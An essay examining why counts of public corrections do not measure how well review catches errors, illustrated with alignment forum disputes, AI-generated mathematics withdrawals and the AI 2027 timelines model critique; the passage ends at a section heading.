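# What public correction records show, and fail to show, about how well review catches errors in alignment research

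## How alignment research gets corrected in public, and one correction in detail

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Much of it first appears on internet forums, preprint servers or the websites of research organisations, and some of it is never submitted to a journal. Authors send drafts to colleagues, readers argue in comment threads, critics write rebuttals, and sponsors occasionally pay people for finding mistakes. People tend to judge how well this checking works by the corrections they have seen. One well-documented correction took place in August 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion site that carries a good deal of alignment research.

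### The Botvinick post

On 12 August 2020 a LessWrong member posted notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at the AI company DeepMind, about the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms. Botvinick and colleagues had published experiments in 2018 in which they trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, on a series of related tasks. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward. The network kept improving at a task even after the researchers froze its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. They concluded that training had produced a second learning algorithm that ran in the network's moment-to-moment activity.

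The result mattered to alignment researchers because they already worried about mesa-optimisation, where training produces a model that runs its own search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal its developers intended. An unplanned learning algorithm looked like an early example. One reader commented that the result was evidence that mesa-optimisation is likely and hard to avoid. LessWrong's moderators curated the post, meaning they recommended it to readers, and it received 58 karma (net votes) on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment researchers with its own vote count. According to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter summarising work in the field, no post had ever scored higher there.

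On 19 August Shah objected that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. Each training episode gave the network a new set of options without revealing which gave the highest reward, so the network could score well only by trying them, observing the rewards and settling on the best one. Shah argued that any network that masters such a task must change its behaviour in response to what it observes, much as a network playing Pong responds to the ball's position, and that the result was therefore almost no evidence that networks develop an internal search process.

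Immediately after the comment, the enthusiastic reader added a note of doubt, and the moderator who had curated the post withdrew most of the endorsement. The post also began to lose votes. Shah had not intended this, since he blamed the community for the failure and thought the author had done nothing wrong.

So the forum dealt with a flaw in its most popular post within a week. In a reply to Shah, however, Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term mesa-optimisation, wrote that he had already made a similar objection in private to another forum member, Adam Shimi. He had told Shimi that nothing in the post was new and that it was no evidence about the internal structure of models. He then upvoted the post and chose not to comment. If Shah had not objected, the only public sign of Hubinger's view would have been a vote in the post's favour.

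A commenter called Nevan had made part of the point in public. Nevan argued that the network might be following a very simple rule, such as mostly picking whichever image had given the best reward over the last ten steps, and that such a system is not a mesa-optimiser. Another commenter replied that the researchers' measurements suggested something richer, close to a running statistical estimate of which option was best. A follow-up post had also already built on the Botvinick result, and its author told Shah that it had been meant to convey two of his points. Because several people had noticed parts of the flaw, it is hard to say how much credit Shah's comment deserves.

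Shah joined in reluctantly. He explained that he did so because the post had collected so much karma, had been curated and had influenced another post. He also said that he had limited time and did not think repeating himself in forum comments was a great use of it. He probably would not have commented on a post with the same flaw and a tenth of the votes. The curator had relied mostly on two colleagues' judgement and partly on not having seen much disagreement. A lack of visible disagreement is a weak signal when someone as well placed as Hubinger can disagree and say nothing. Another participant noted that a moderator must have promoted the post from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum by hand, and suspected that readers treat promotion as a sign of quality. Votes, promotion and curation each made the post look sounder, but it is not clear that any of them involved a careful check of the central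 inference. Shah later put the chance that most upvoters had missed the point at 98%. He added that this was not the first time readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion without a correction from him.

The post's author disputed parts of the correction. The author found several of Shah's arguments confusing, and asked how the researchers could have been surprised by something so elementary when all but one of them had published machine learning papers. The author also pointed to an OpenAI paper that described a very similar set-up in similar terms. Shah conceded that one can reasonably describe the network as having given rise to a separate learning algorithm, and that this learning takes place in the network's activity while its weights stay fixed. The curator withdrew the endorsement while admitting to not having vetted Shah's comment either. Hubinger had reached the same view as Shah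 before reading his comment, which is a fairly good reason to think Shah was right about the evidence. But no editor or referee ruled on the question, and someone who read only the edited endorsement would not learn how much of Shah's objection remained after the exchange.

### The channels

Forum comments are one of several channels, or routes by which someone can find an error. These channels differ a good deal in when they operate and in what an outsider can later see.

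| Channel | When it operates | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Draft readers | Before posting | Usually nothing beyond a line of thanks |
| Forum comments | From the first hours after posting | The comment, and any edit that the author marks |
| Curation | Days or weeks after posting | The recommendation, seldom the reasons or the posts passed over |
| Annual review | One to two years after posting | Written reviews and vote totals |
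| Published critiques | At any time | The whole argument |
| Bounties | While the prize is open | Winning entries, if the sponsor publishes them |
| Replication | After publication | The result, if anyone writes it up |
| Journal and conference referees | Before formal publication | Often only the decision to accept |
| AI checkers | Before or after posting | Nothing, unless someone publishes the output |

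The Alignment Forum was an attempt to build a better channel for review. Its builders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their money into a conference or a journal, but that they now expected an online forum to offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. A beta version opened on 10 July 2018 and the official launch followed on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. Review did become faster, but it is harder to tell whether it became more comprehensive, and some of the forum's members were soon asking for something more systematic.

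Six months after the Botvinick thread, Shimi and two others set out to learn what a proper review of a forum post would look like. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, adamShimi (2021) asked members to propose candidates and said that he, like many people, commented mostly on posts close to his own research. Several answers came from authors who wanted criticism and had not received it. Charlie Steiner offered a post that had never had any feedback. Gordon Worley offered the summary of a published paper that readers had barely engaged with, and could not tell whether they disagreed, found it too obvious, or had some other reason. When a post has no critical comments, the page does not show whether readers checked the argument and found it sound or nobody read it closely.

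John Wentworth wrote that much of what people post on the forum is exploratory, and that the community has to tolerate loose ends so that people can share half-formed ideas. At other times, an author is confident in a claim and wants readers to try their hardest to refute it. The forum's ordinary comments don't clearly separate the two cases. Wentworth asked for the harder scrutiny on five of his own posts, and said he would accept as valid the objections that a framing was wrong or that a claim was true but useless. Shimi had a similar idea, in which authors could request a review of polished work that would end in a visible tag. Such a scheme would cover only authors who asked for review, but a lack of objections to their work would be some evidence that it was sound, because readers would know that somebody had looked for problems.

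Daniel Kokotajlo suggested going down the list of posts by karma, reasoning that flaws matter more in work that many people like. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it also means that the errors people find will come disproportionately from popular posts, as in the Botvinick case. Kokotajlo first nominated a post arguing that a much-cited argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann fails. People still seemed to regard the original argument as correct, and Kokotajlo wanted a third party to work out who was right. The critique was already public, but it was still unclear whether the original contained an error.

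The project led to a short, unofficial series. *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, by Shimi, Collman and Perret, described it as a way to better understand peer review for the field. Two years later, in a 2023 discussion, Shah doubted that a review process would help. He argued that reviewers would need better judgement than the authors, and that typical commenters did not seem to know enough machine learning to assess the details of a technical paper. Collman replied that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the authors, not fewer. Shah granted the point but still predicted that reviewers would not catch much, and neither had a measurement to support his view.

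LessWrong has one regular procedure for reassessing old posts, the Annual Review, which it describes as something like the site's peer review. Members nominate posts that are one to two years old, write reviews for about a month, and vote. The delay allows time for flaws to surface and enthusiasm to fade. But the review covers few posts. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (February 2026) reports that members nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024, and that 196, about 4% of the year's posts, ended up with at least one review and a positive vote total. These figures cover all subjects, not only alignment, and 94 people wrote the reviews. The rules also favor praise. A post needs a written review to reach the final vote, so a member who thinks a neglected post is wrong has some reason not to be the first to review it.

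Unlike forum readers, referees read nearly everything submitted to them, but most of their work is not public. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for the field, argue that existing journals often lack familiarity with the alignment literature and that machine learning conferences rely on rushed, weakly motivated reviewers. They also find forum feedback extremely uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. (They have a journal to promote, but Shah's reasons for entering the Botvinick thread fit their description of forums.) They plan to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 for each paper, and to keep the discussion between reviewers and authors confidential. For an accepted paper, one reviewer will write a public "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs describing strengths, weaknesses and caveats. Authors who find its wording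 unacceptable may withdraw the paper, in which case the journal publishes nothing.

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its first acceptance criterion is correctness, and it welcomes refutations of published results, which would give critics a more formal outlet than a comment thread. It also requires authors to post a preprint, so an outsider could compare the preprint with the accepted version and see some of the changes that review prompted. A rejected paper has no accepted version to compare, so the public would learn of a fatal flaw found in review only if a reviewer chose to post their comments.

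AI checkers are the newest channel and by far the cheapest. In a survey of automated tools, the Alignment Journal describes a pilot at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as the boldest experiment so far. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review, at a cost of under a dollar per paper. Across 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, and one of the widest gaps was in detecting technical errors. Of the reviewers, 46.6% said that the AI caught problems humans would struggle to catch, 49.4% said that it missed things humans would catch, and only 13.8% said that it changed their evaluation. These are opinions about usefulness from people who did not know how many errors the papers contained. The journal plans to give editors an automated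 list of checkable problems when a paper arrives, and to show referees an AI report only after they have filed their own, so that they do not anchor on it. The tools' findings will go first to editors, referees and authors, and may never become public.

### Errors, catches and the correction record

In judging review, an error is a false claim, an invalid step, a miscalculation, or a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence. The Botvinick case is of the last kind. Nobody in the thread disputed the experiments, and one commenter had reproduced some of them. Replicating the results would not have exposed the problem, because Shah disputed what they were evidence for.

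A catch is a real error that a channel finds, whether or not anyone makes the finding public. If Shah was right, both his comment and Hubinger's private remark were catches. A mistaken objection is not a catch, however many people it persuades.

The correction record consists of the public comments, edits, errata, changelogs, withdrawals and retractions that document errors people find in published work. Shah's comment became part of it on 19 August 2020. Hubinger's remark is in the record only because he later decided to mention it.

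The catch rate of a channel is the share of the errors present in the work it examined that the channel finds. Medical statisticians call the same quantity sensitivity, and researchers who study search engines call it recall. If a body of work contains *N* errors and a channel finds *k* of them, then

catch rate = *k* / *N*.

People who ask whether forum comments or referees "work" usually have in mind the catch rate, the share of errors these channels catch, or something close to it. The evidence they have is the correction record, a collection of episodes like the Botvinick thread, some better documented than others. The question is how much anyone can infer about the catch rate from such a collection.

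## Why a count of corrections is not a catch rate

When people point to past corrections as evidence that review works, they usually leave most of the argument unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The corrections on the list are real catches.
2. They fairly represent the errors that were present.
3. The channel that gets the credit found them.
4. Without that channel, the errors would have stood.

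The conclusion is that the channel works well.

Each premise needs its own support. Somebody competent has to check that each correction is right, because a confident critic can be wrong. Judging whether the corrections are typical requires some knowledge of the errors that are not on the list. Crediting the right channel requires a history of who noticed the problem first, which public threads seldom contain. Hubinger's objection to the Botvinick post could easily have stayed private. The claim that an error would otherwise have stood is counterfactual, so supporting it requires a comparison with similar work that the channel did not examine.

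Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A channel can make a dozen real, typical and correctly credited catches that nobody else would have made, and still miss nearly every error.

### From errors in drafts to visible corrections

An error has to pass through several stages before it becomes a public correction. The author has to post it, a reader has to find it, and then someone has to report it and get the author or publisher to acknowledge it. So

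visible corrections = errors in drafts × share surviving to posting × share found publicly × share of finds that are reported and acknowledged

or, in symbols, *V* = *D* × *s* × *f* × *r*.

An outsider can count *V* but usually knows none of the other four quantities. The catch rate of public review is *f*. The catch rate of draft review is 1 − *s* if authors fix every error their draft readers find and add no new ones.

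The number of public corrections can depend heavily on what share of errors survives until a work is posted. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated 50 theorem statements from a leading journal into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. After people had written and reviewed all 50, the team ran several AI audits, found mistakes in 11 of the translations, and fixed them before release. Nobody has found another mistake since. The dataset therefore has no public corrections, although more than a fifth of its statements were still wrong after human review.

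Suppose two forums each have 12 visible corrections in a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that readers report every error they find and authors acknowledge every report.

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in drafts | 100 | 400 |
| Share surviving to posting | 20% | 90% |
| Errors posted | 20 | 360 |
| Share found publicly | 60% | 3.3% |
| Visible corrections | 12 | 12 |
| Errors still standing | 8 | 348 |

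Forum A has good draft readers and good commenters. Forum B has neither, and its readers are relying on 348 wrong claims or steps. Yet both forums have 12 corrections, so the count can't distinguish them. Twelve corrections are consistent with any catch rate above zero. The rate would be 100% if 12 errors had been posted, 50% if 24 had, and 1% if 1,200 had.

All four premises could also be true of Forum B. Its 12 corrections could be real and a fair sample of the 360 posted errors, and its commenters could have found all 12 when no other channel would have. A fair sample shows what kinds of error are present, but not how many there are.

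Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret, because better review can lower the count or raise it. If Forum A's draft readers improve so that only 10 errors reach the site, commenters with the same 60% catch rate will produce 6 corrections instead of 12. If Forum B's commenters double their catch rate, the number of corrections there will double to 24.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members that passed some filter. A list of corrections is filtered by detection, since it includes only errors that someone caught. The probability that an error on the list was caught is therefore 1, whether review catches 60% of all errors or 3%. The catch rate is instead the probability that an error present in the work was caught. A longer list does not help to estimate it, because it still leaves out the errors that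 nobody caught.

A correction record also overrepresents errors that are easy to catch. Suppose a body of work contains 20 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and readers catch half of the obvious errors and 2% of the subtle ones. The record will list 10 obvious errors and two subtle ones, even though five in six errors are subtle and readers have caught only a tenth of the total. Someone who took the record as representative would wrongly conclude that most errors are obvious and that readers are good at finding them.

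*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes MathErrataBench, a benchmark meant to measure how well models find faults in research mathematics. Its builders were concerned that planted errors can be unnatural ones that no mathematician would make, so they used corrections that authors had made to their own preprints in later versions. The errors are therefore realistic and have known answers, but someone had already noticed each one and thought it worth fixing. A model that found 80% of them would have an 80% catch rate for errors that authors eventually notice. Its catch rate for other errors could be much lower, since those are probably harder to see, although a machine may not find the same errors hard to spot as a person does.

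### The mistake index

Forum users tend to take a visible correction as a sign of healthy review. Some researchers who study journals have read corrections the other way. Margalida and Colomer (2016), in *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality*, used a "mistake index":

mistake index = corrections published / items published.

They suggested that the index could serve as a rough measure of scientific and editorial quality, with a higher value meaning that referees and editors missed more errors. From 1993 to 2014 it averaged 1.4% at *Nature*, 1.9% at *Science* and 1.2% at *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. In the last five years of that period the averages were 1.8%, 2.1% and 1.4%. The upward trend over the whole period was statistically significant at *Nature* and *PNAS*, but not at *Science*.

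Margalida and Colomer saw that such a rise could mean that refereeing and editing had got worse, or that people had got better at detecting errors and journals more willing to publish corrections. They added that a low number of corrections might reflect an unwillingness to admit mistakes. The index goes up if more errors reach print, but also if readers find more of them or editors acknowledge more of them, which are improvements. If Forums A and B each published 1,000 posts, both would have an index of 1.2%. Doubling the catch rate at Forum B would raise its index to 2.4%, and an editor who relied on the index would conclude that the forum had got worse.

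A score of zero is no easier to interpret. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, one of 16 journals that Margalida and Colomer compared, published 563 items and no corrections. Its editors may have been unusually careful, they may have been reluctant to print corrections, or its readers may not have reported errors. The index also depends on the denominator. In 2014, *Nature* and the much larger *PLOS ONE* both had an index of 2.2% when the denominator was everything they published. When it was only research papers, the index rose to 6.4% for *Nature* but only 2.3% for *PLOS ONE*, because *Nature* also publishes a lot of news and correspondence.

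The count also depends on when someone makes it. Corrections that Margalida and Colomer classed as severe appeared 468 days after publication on average, compared with 186 days for mild ones, such as fixes to typographical errors. A count for recent work will therefore miss many serious corrections. The 468-day average probably understates how long serious errors last, since it leaves out errors that nobody has corrected.

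An editor could still use the index to track a single journal over time, but only after showing that most of the formula had stayed constant. If submissions were no worse than before, referees no less strict and editors no more willing to print corrections, a rise in the index would mean readers were finding more errors. Margalida and Colomer did not have the data to hold those factors constant.

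### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems in a public repository. An unreleased AI model had produced most of the work. The next day, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. In a repository notice cited in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI attributed the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and updating an obsolete citation, according to Infobae (2026).

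OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, but this withdrawal rate is not an error rate. One mistake caused all three withdrawals, so counting mistakes instead gives one in 722, or 0.1%. Withdrawals also leave out errors that the company could repair. Counting every manuscript that OpenAI withdrew or revised gives 17 in 722, or 2.4%. Some of those changes were minor, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a report in The Conversation that some of the corrected manuscripts had contained faults that invalidated their conclusions. None of these figures includes errors that nobody had found by 7 October.

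The denominator is also a problem, because 722 counts every manuscript posted, whether or not anyone had checked it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's notes in the repository, the results are at different stages of verification and roughly 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half of the results had been posted without full verification.

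Outside mathematicians had hardly begun checking the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 connected with his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming to go through. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Few people will correct a paper that experts cannot follow, even if it contains many errors.

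Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean. The sign error is consistent with that worry, but a single mistake can't show how common such errors are.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI mathematics preprints, all of which claimed progress on a central problem. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, and the main conclusions survived revision. These were prominent papers, not a random sample, so eleven out of eleven is not an error rate for the 722, and neither is three out of 722. The two figures also use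 different definitions of an error, because a paper can contain a nontrivial mistake and still not need withdrawing. But all eleven preprints had been checked closely, which probably explains a good part of the gap between 100% and 0.4%.

The 0.4% is also not a catch rate, which would require dividing by the number of errors, or at least by the number of seriously flawed manuscripts. If the three withdrawn manuscripts were the only ones with a fatal flaw, then whoever found the sign error caught every fatally flawed manuscript, and the catch rate was 100%. If 5% of the manuscripts had a fatal flaw, that would be 36 manuscripts, and three withdrawals would be a catch rate of about 8%. If 20% did, the catch rate would be about 2%. The release provides no way to tell which of these rates is right.

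It is unclear who found the error. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reported that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts after experts detected it. Fakti.bg reported that, according to OpenAI, an internal audit found the problems. Both could be true if a message from an outside mathematician prompted the audit. If outsiders found the error, public scrutiny worked and whatever checks OpenAI ran before posting failed. If OpenAI's staff found it unprompted, the withdrawals are almost no evidence of how well outside mathematicians catch errors. In either case, nobody knows whether someone else would have noticed the sign error a week later.

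### Mistaken, trivial and disputed corrections

Counts of corrections miss many errors, but they also include some reported errors that aren't real. The share of reported errors that are real is called precision, and it can be well below 100%. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs. Two experts checked all of them and confirmed 26, a precision of 90%. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a more extensive published one and flagged the omission of a case that the statement to be proved did not include.

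Precision was much lower in *LeanPRM* (2026), which describes a large set of proofs whose steps a program labelled as right or wrong by translating them into Lean and seeing where the check failed. An audit covered 100 of the proofs, including 47 that the program had labelled incorrect, and found an error in only 27 of those 47, a precision of 57%. The problem was often in the translation rather than the mathematics, and the researchers later removed proofs whose first failure was a translation error. At the same precision, only about seven of the 12 corrections at Forum A would be real catches. Public corrections are probably more reliable than a program's first pass, because an author or editor has usually had a chance to object. Someone still has to check them before counting them, because an author may concede a point to end an argument without confirming that it is correct.

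Trivial corrections are a bigger problem in journals. Margalida and Colomer examined 1,428 corrections to articles in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* and classed 34.7% as mild, 47.7% as moderate and 17.6%, or about 250, as severe. Mild corrections covered typing errors and mistakes in titles, addresses and authors' names, while severe ones made important changes to the figures, results or conclusions. Printing introduced 5% of the mistakes at *Nature*, 2.7% at *Science* and 18.4% at *PNAS*, after the authors had approved the final proofs. Referees could not have caught these mistakes, but each one still raises the journal's mistake index.

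Software repositories produce similarly mixed counts. By 2 October 2026 FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 mathematical statements written in Lean, had accepted 511 fixes to statements that did not express the intended mathematics. The ratio of fixes to statements is 14%, but the share of statements that were wrong could be lower, because one statement may have needed several fixes, or higher, because nobody knows how many faulty statements remain.

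Other corrections are hard to classify because people disagree about what was wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and supplied a Lean formalization with the written proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the two do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* notes that the critics did not tie their claim about the mismatch to any judgment on whether the written proof is correct. Hansen's team caught a real error if the claim under review is that a computer has checked the written proof, but they may not have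 caught one if the claim is that OpenAI has solved the problem.

*Science* issued an expression of concern about a 2024 study which found that talking to an AI chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The authors had found inconsistencies in their own data. They say that a reanalysis upholds the findings, according to a summary in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. In a count of notices, this one would weigh the same as a notice about a study whose main result had collapsed.

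### What a correction does prove

A correction does show that a channel, such as forum comments, can catch that kind of error, even though a count of corrections doesn't show what share of such errors the channel catches. Some critics of forums doubt that comments ever amount to serious review, and a single confirmed catch of a serious error is enough to refute them.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve independent rounds of AI checks found no error in an early draft. A new tool, OSVerify, then found one and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected. This example shows that OSVerify can find an error that a dozen other checks missed, but not how often it does. To measure that, someone would need to run it on many proofs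 and track the errors it missed as well as the ones it found.

A correction also shows only that people can catch similar errors in similar conditions. OpenAI's sign error was a slip in a calculation, and finding it does not show that someone can spot a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence. Conditions matter at least as much. If Shah's objection was right, the Botvinick thread is good evidence that commenters can catch a conceptual error in a widely read post. It is much weaker evidence about the hundreds of posts that get little attention, which Shah would probably have passed over. A long and varied list of corrections supports a broader claim, because each new kind of error and each obscure post adds to what commenters have shown they can do.

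Even a very long list of corrections shows only that reviewers can catch errors, not how often they do. Twelve confirmed catches mean that there were at least 12 errors, but showing that the catch rate is high requires an upper limit on the number of errors. If someone established that a forum's posts contained no more than 40 errors, 12 catches would mean a catch rate of at least 30%. The corrections can't provide that limit, because there could always be another undiscovered error. It has to come from another source, for instance from planting a known number of errors in a text and counting how many the reviewers find.

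## Errors fixed before anyone outside sees them

Some errors are missing from the correction record because someone fixed them before the work was posted. In the correction formula, these private fixes lower the share of errors that survive to posting.

An author may rerun a calculation and notice a slip, or a colleague may point out a mistake in a shared draft. A referee, a replication assistant or a program may find one in a formal check before publication. An author who expects a demanding reader may also take more care and never make the error, which isn't strictly a fix but has the same effect on what readers see. Edits made after posting change a public document, but they leave almost as little trace as private fixes if the author doesn't mark them.

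| How the error disappears | What might reveal it |
|---|---|
| The author rechecks the work | Old drafts or code, if the author kept them |
| A draft reader objects | The comments on the shared draft |
| A journal or program checks the work before publication | The journal's files, or an earlier preprint |
| The author expects scrutiny and takes more care | Only a comparison with authors who did not expect it |
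| The author silently edits the posted version | An archived copy of the old page |

Catching an error privately is also different from fixing it. If a draft reader finds a real error and the author rejects the objection, the error is posted anyway. An author who cuts a section for length may remove an error that nobody had noticed.

### Drafts in private Google Docs

In 2019 Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked why so much discussion of AI safety was happening in private Google Docs. Drafts that Dai had been invited to read quickly attracted long discussions, often with about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some of the commenters almost never took part in public forums. Dai thought this wasteful because arguments that the author disagreed with or had no room for would never reach the public.

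This is one person's impression, based on the drafts they happened to see. It is also a count of comments rather than errors, and Dai noted that some only pointed out typos. Still, if even a small share of the comments identified real mistakes, draft readers could easily be catching more errors than forum commenters.

The people who replied gave several reasons for preferring private criticism. Someone who represents an organisation may not want an off-the-cuff thought on the record. Comments in a Google Doc appear beside the sentence they concern, and an invitation makes readers feel that the author wants their help. One respondent said that polishing a comment for a public forum took three to five times as long, which often put them off commenting. Another, writing as an author, said that circulating a draft privately let them choose the best critics, draw on existing relationships and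 make embarrassing mistakes out of sight. They argued that this also helped the wider community, because a small group could refine early work before anyone staked their reputation on it.

Dai preferred the opposite. A reviewer who made a poor comment on a private draft might not be invited to review the next one, and Dai had seen a couple of important drafts only after hearing of them by accident and asking for access. Private review depends on who knows whom, so a critic outside the author's circle may never see the draft.

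Someone suggested that readers could repost their private comments in public once the work appeared. A member of the LessWrong team replied that in practice people don't. The team member also pointed out that in a Google Doc, the author produces the second draft almost invisibly while working through the comments. This is convenient for the author, but the finished post doesn't show what the first draft got wrong.

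### The review of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published it in April 2025 with five research supplements. In one of them, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting group FutureSearch and used a statistical model to estimate when a leading company would build a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply.

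Hundreds of people reviewed drafts of the text, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, and the project thanks dozens of them by name, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Oliver Habryka, whose team built the website, said the review was the most intense he had seen for any big writing project, with dozens of revisions. The project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error after release, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast.

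The timelines model received very little of this attention. One of its authors later said that the team had sent the write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but that almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. The team had asked a few people to review the model specifically, most notably the FutureSearch forecasters, who then became co-authors. The team mainly wanted estimates of the model's inputs and did not ask for feedback on its structure. The model had received perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario.

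In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model that was almost as long as the model's own write-up. When someone asked Habryka whether the draft reviewers had raised any of the same points, he said he did not know and would have to search the Google Docs comments on about ten versions. The author who described the review said that no reviewer had raised any of them.

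### What the critic found

The model starts from data on the length of tasks AI can complete, collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the system succeeds 80% of the time. The forecasters set the horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025 and projected it forward until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. They gave a 45% weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

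titotal showed that this curve has an odd property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The formula does not include the starting horizon, so a system that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would also reach an infinite horizon in 45 months. A Reddit user had already tried this on the full simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

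Another problem concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters assumed that AI tools made research progress 1.1 times as fast in early 2025, and Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. When titotal ran the formula backwards to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, which, taken literally, meant that AI tools slowed research down at that time.

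The cause was a bug. The code interpolated between the two multipliers on a logarithmic scale, so that halfway to a superhuman coder it used their geometric mean:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus one, and then add the one back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The published model therefore assumed far too much acceleration along the way. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the authors' full reply, reports that fixing this bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. The authors had not run the model backwards before publishing it, and wrote that they would have noticed and fixed the bug if they had. The forecast would then have been better, but the error would not have entered the correction record, and nobody outside the team would have known about it.

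The authors agreed with some of the other criticisms and rejected several of the most important.

| titotal's criticism | The authors' response |
|---|---|
| The formula for research speed gives impossible values for the past | Accepted as a bug |
| A shrinking delay between training and release does not support superexponential growth | Accepted; they removed the argument |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Accepted, though they thought it mattered less than titotal did |
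| The simulation ignores a curve that the write-up fits to benchmark scores | Agreed that the write-up was unclear, but denied misrepresenting the model |
| Superexponential growth has little support | Rejected; they now thought it deserved more than 45% |
| The curve reaches infinity from any starting point | Rejected as a reason to abandon the curve |
| People should not base life decisions on such a model | Rejected; they thought a flawed model better than intuition alone |

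On the starting point, they argued that the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon to nanoseconds should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, but it isn't evidence for the 10% figure. The authors also conceded that they hadn't thought through superexponential growth well enough when they published. The bug was clearly a real error, but it is still disputed whether the objection to the curve identified another.

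The project paid $500 to titotal and the same amount to Peter Johnson, who had pointed out problems with the model earlier. Lifland said in episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, that Johnson never wrote a big post about them. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had also looked through the simulation code and distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but had neither caught nor written up the full problem. As in the Botvinick thread, several people had doubts, and the long public critique was the most visible.

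Together, the fixes prompted by titotal and Johnson and a few smaller ones the authors initiated themselves moved the median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In July 2025, Lifland also moved his personal median for artificial general intelligence to 2033, partly because of these corrections, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. So errors that mattered a good deal to the forecast got past the hundreds of draft readers. Those readers may also have removed many other errors from the scenario, but nobody has published a count.

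Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal posted it, and at least two other people read the draft. At least one mistake survived. titotal wrongly said the authors had left a parameter out of their write-up, when it was there in a table. The authors pointed this out, and titotal corrected the post with a visible note and an apology. Nobody has said how many mistakes Lifland's reading removed, so readers of the published critique can't tell whether he found nearly all of them or very few.

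### Silent edits

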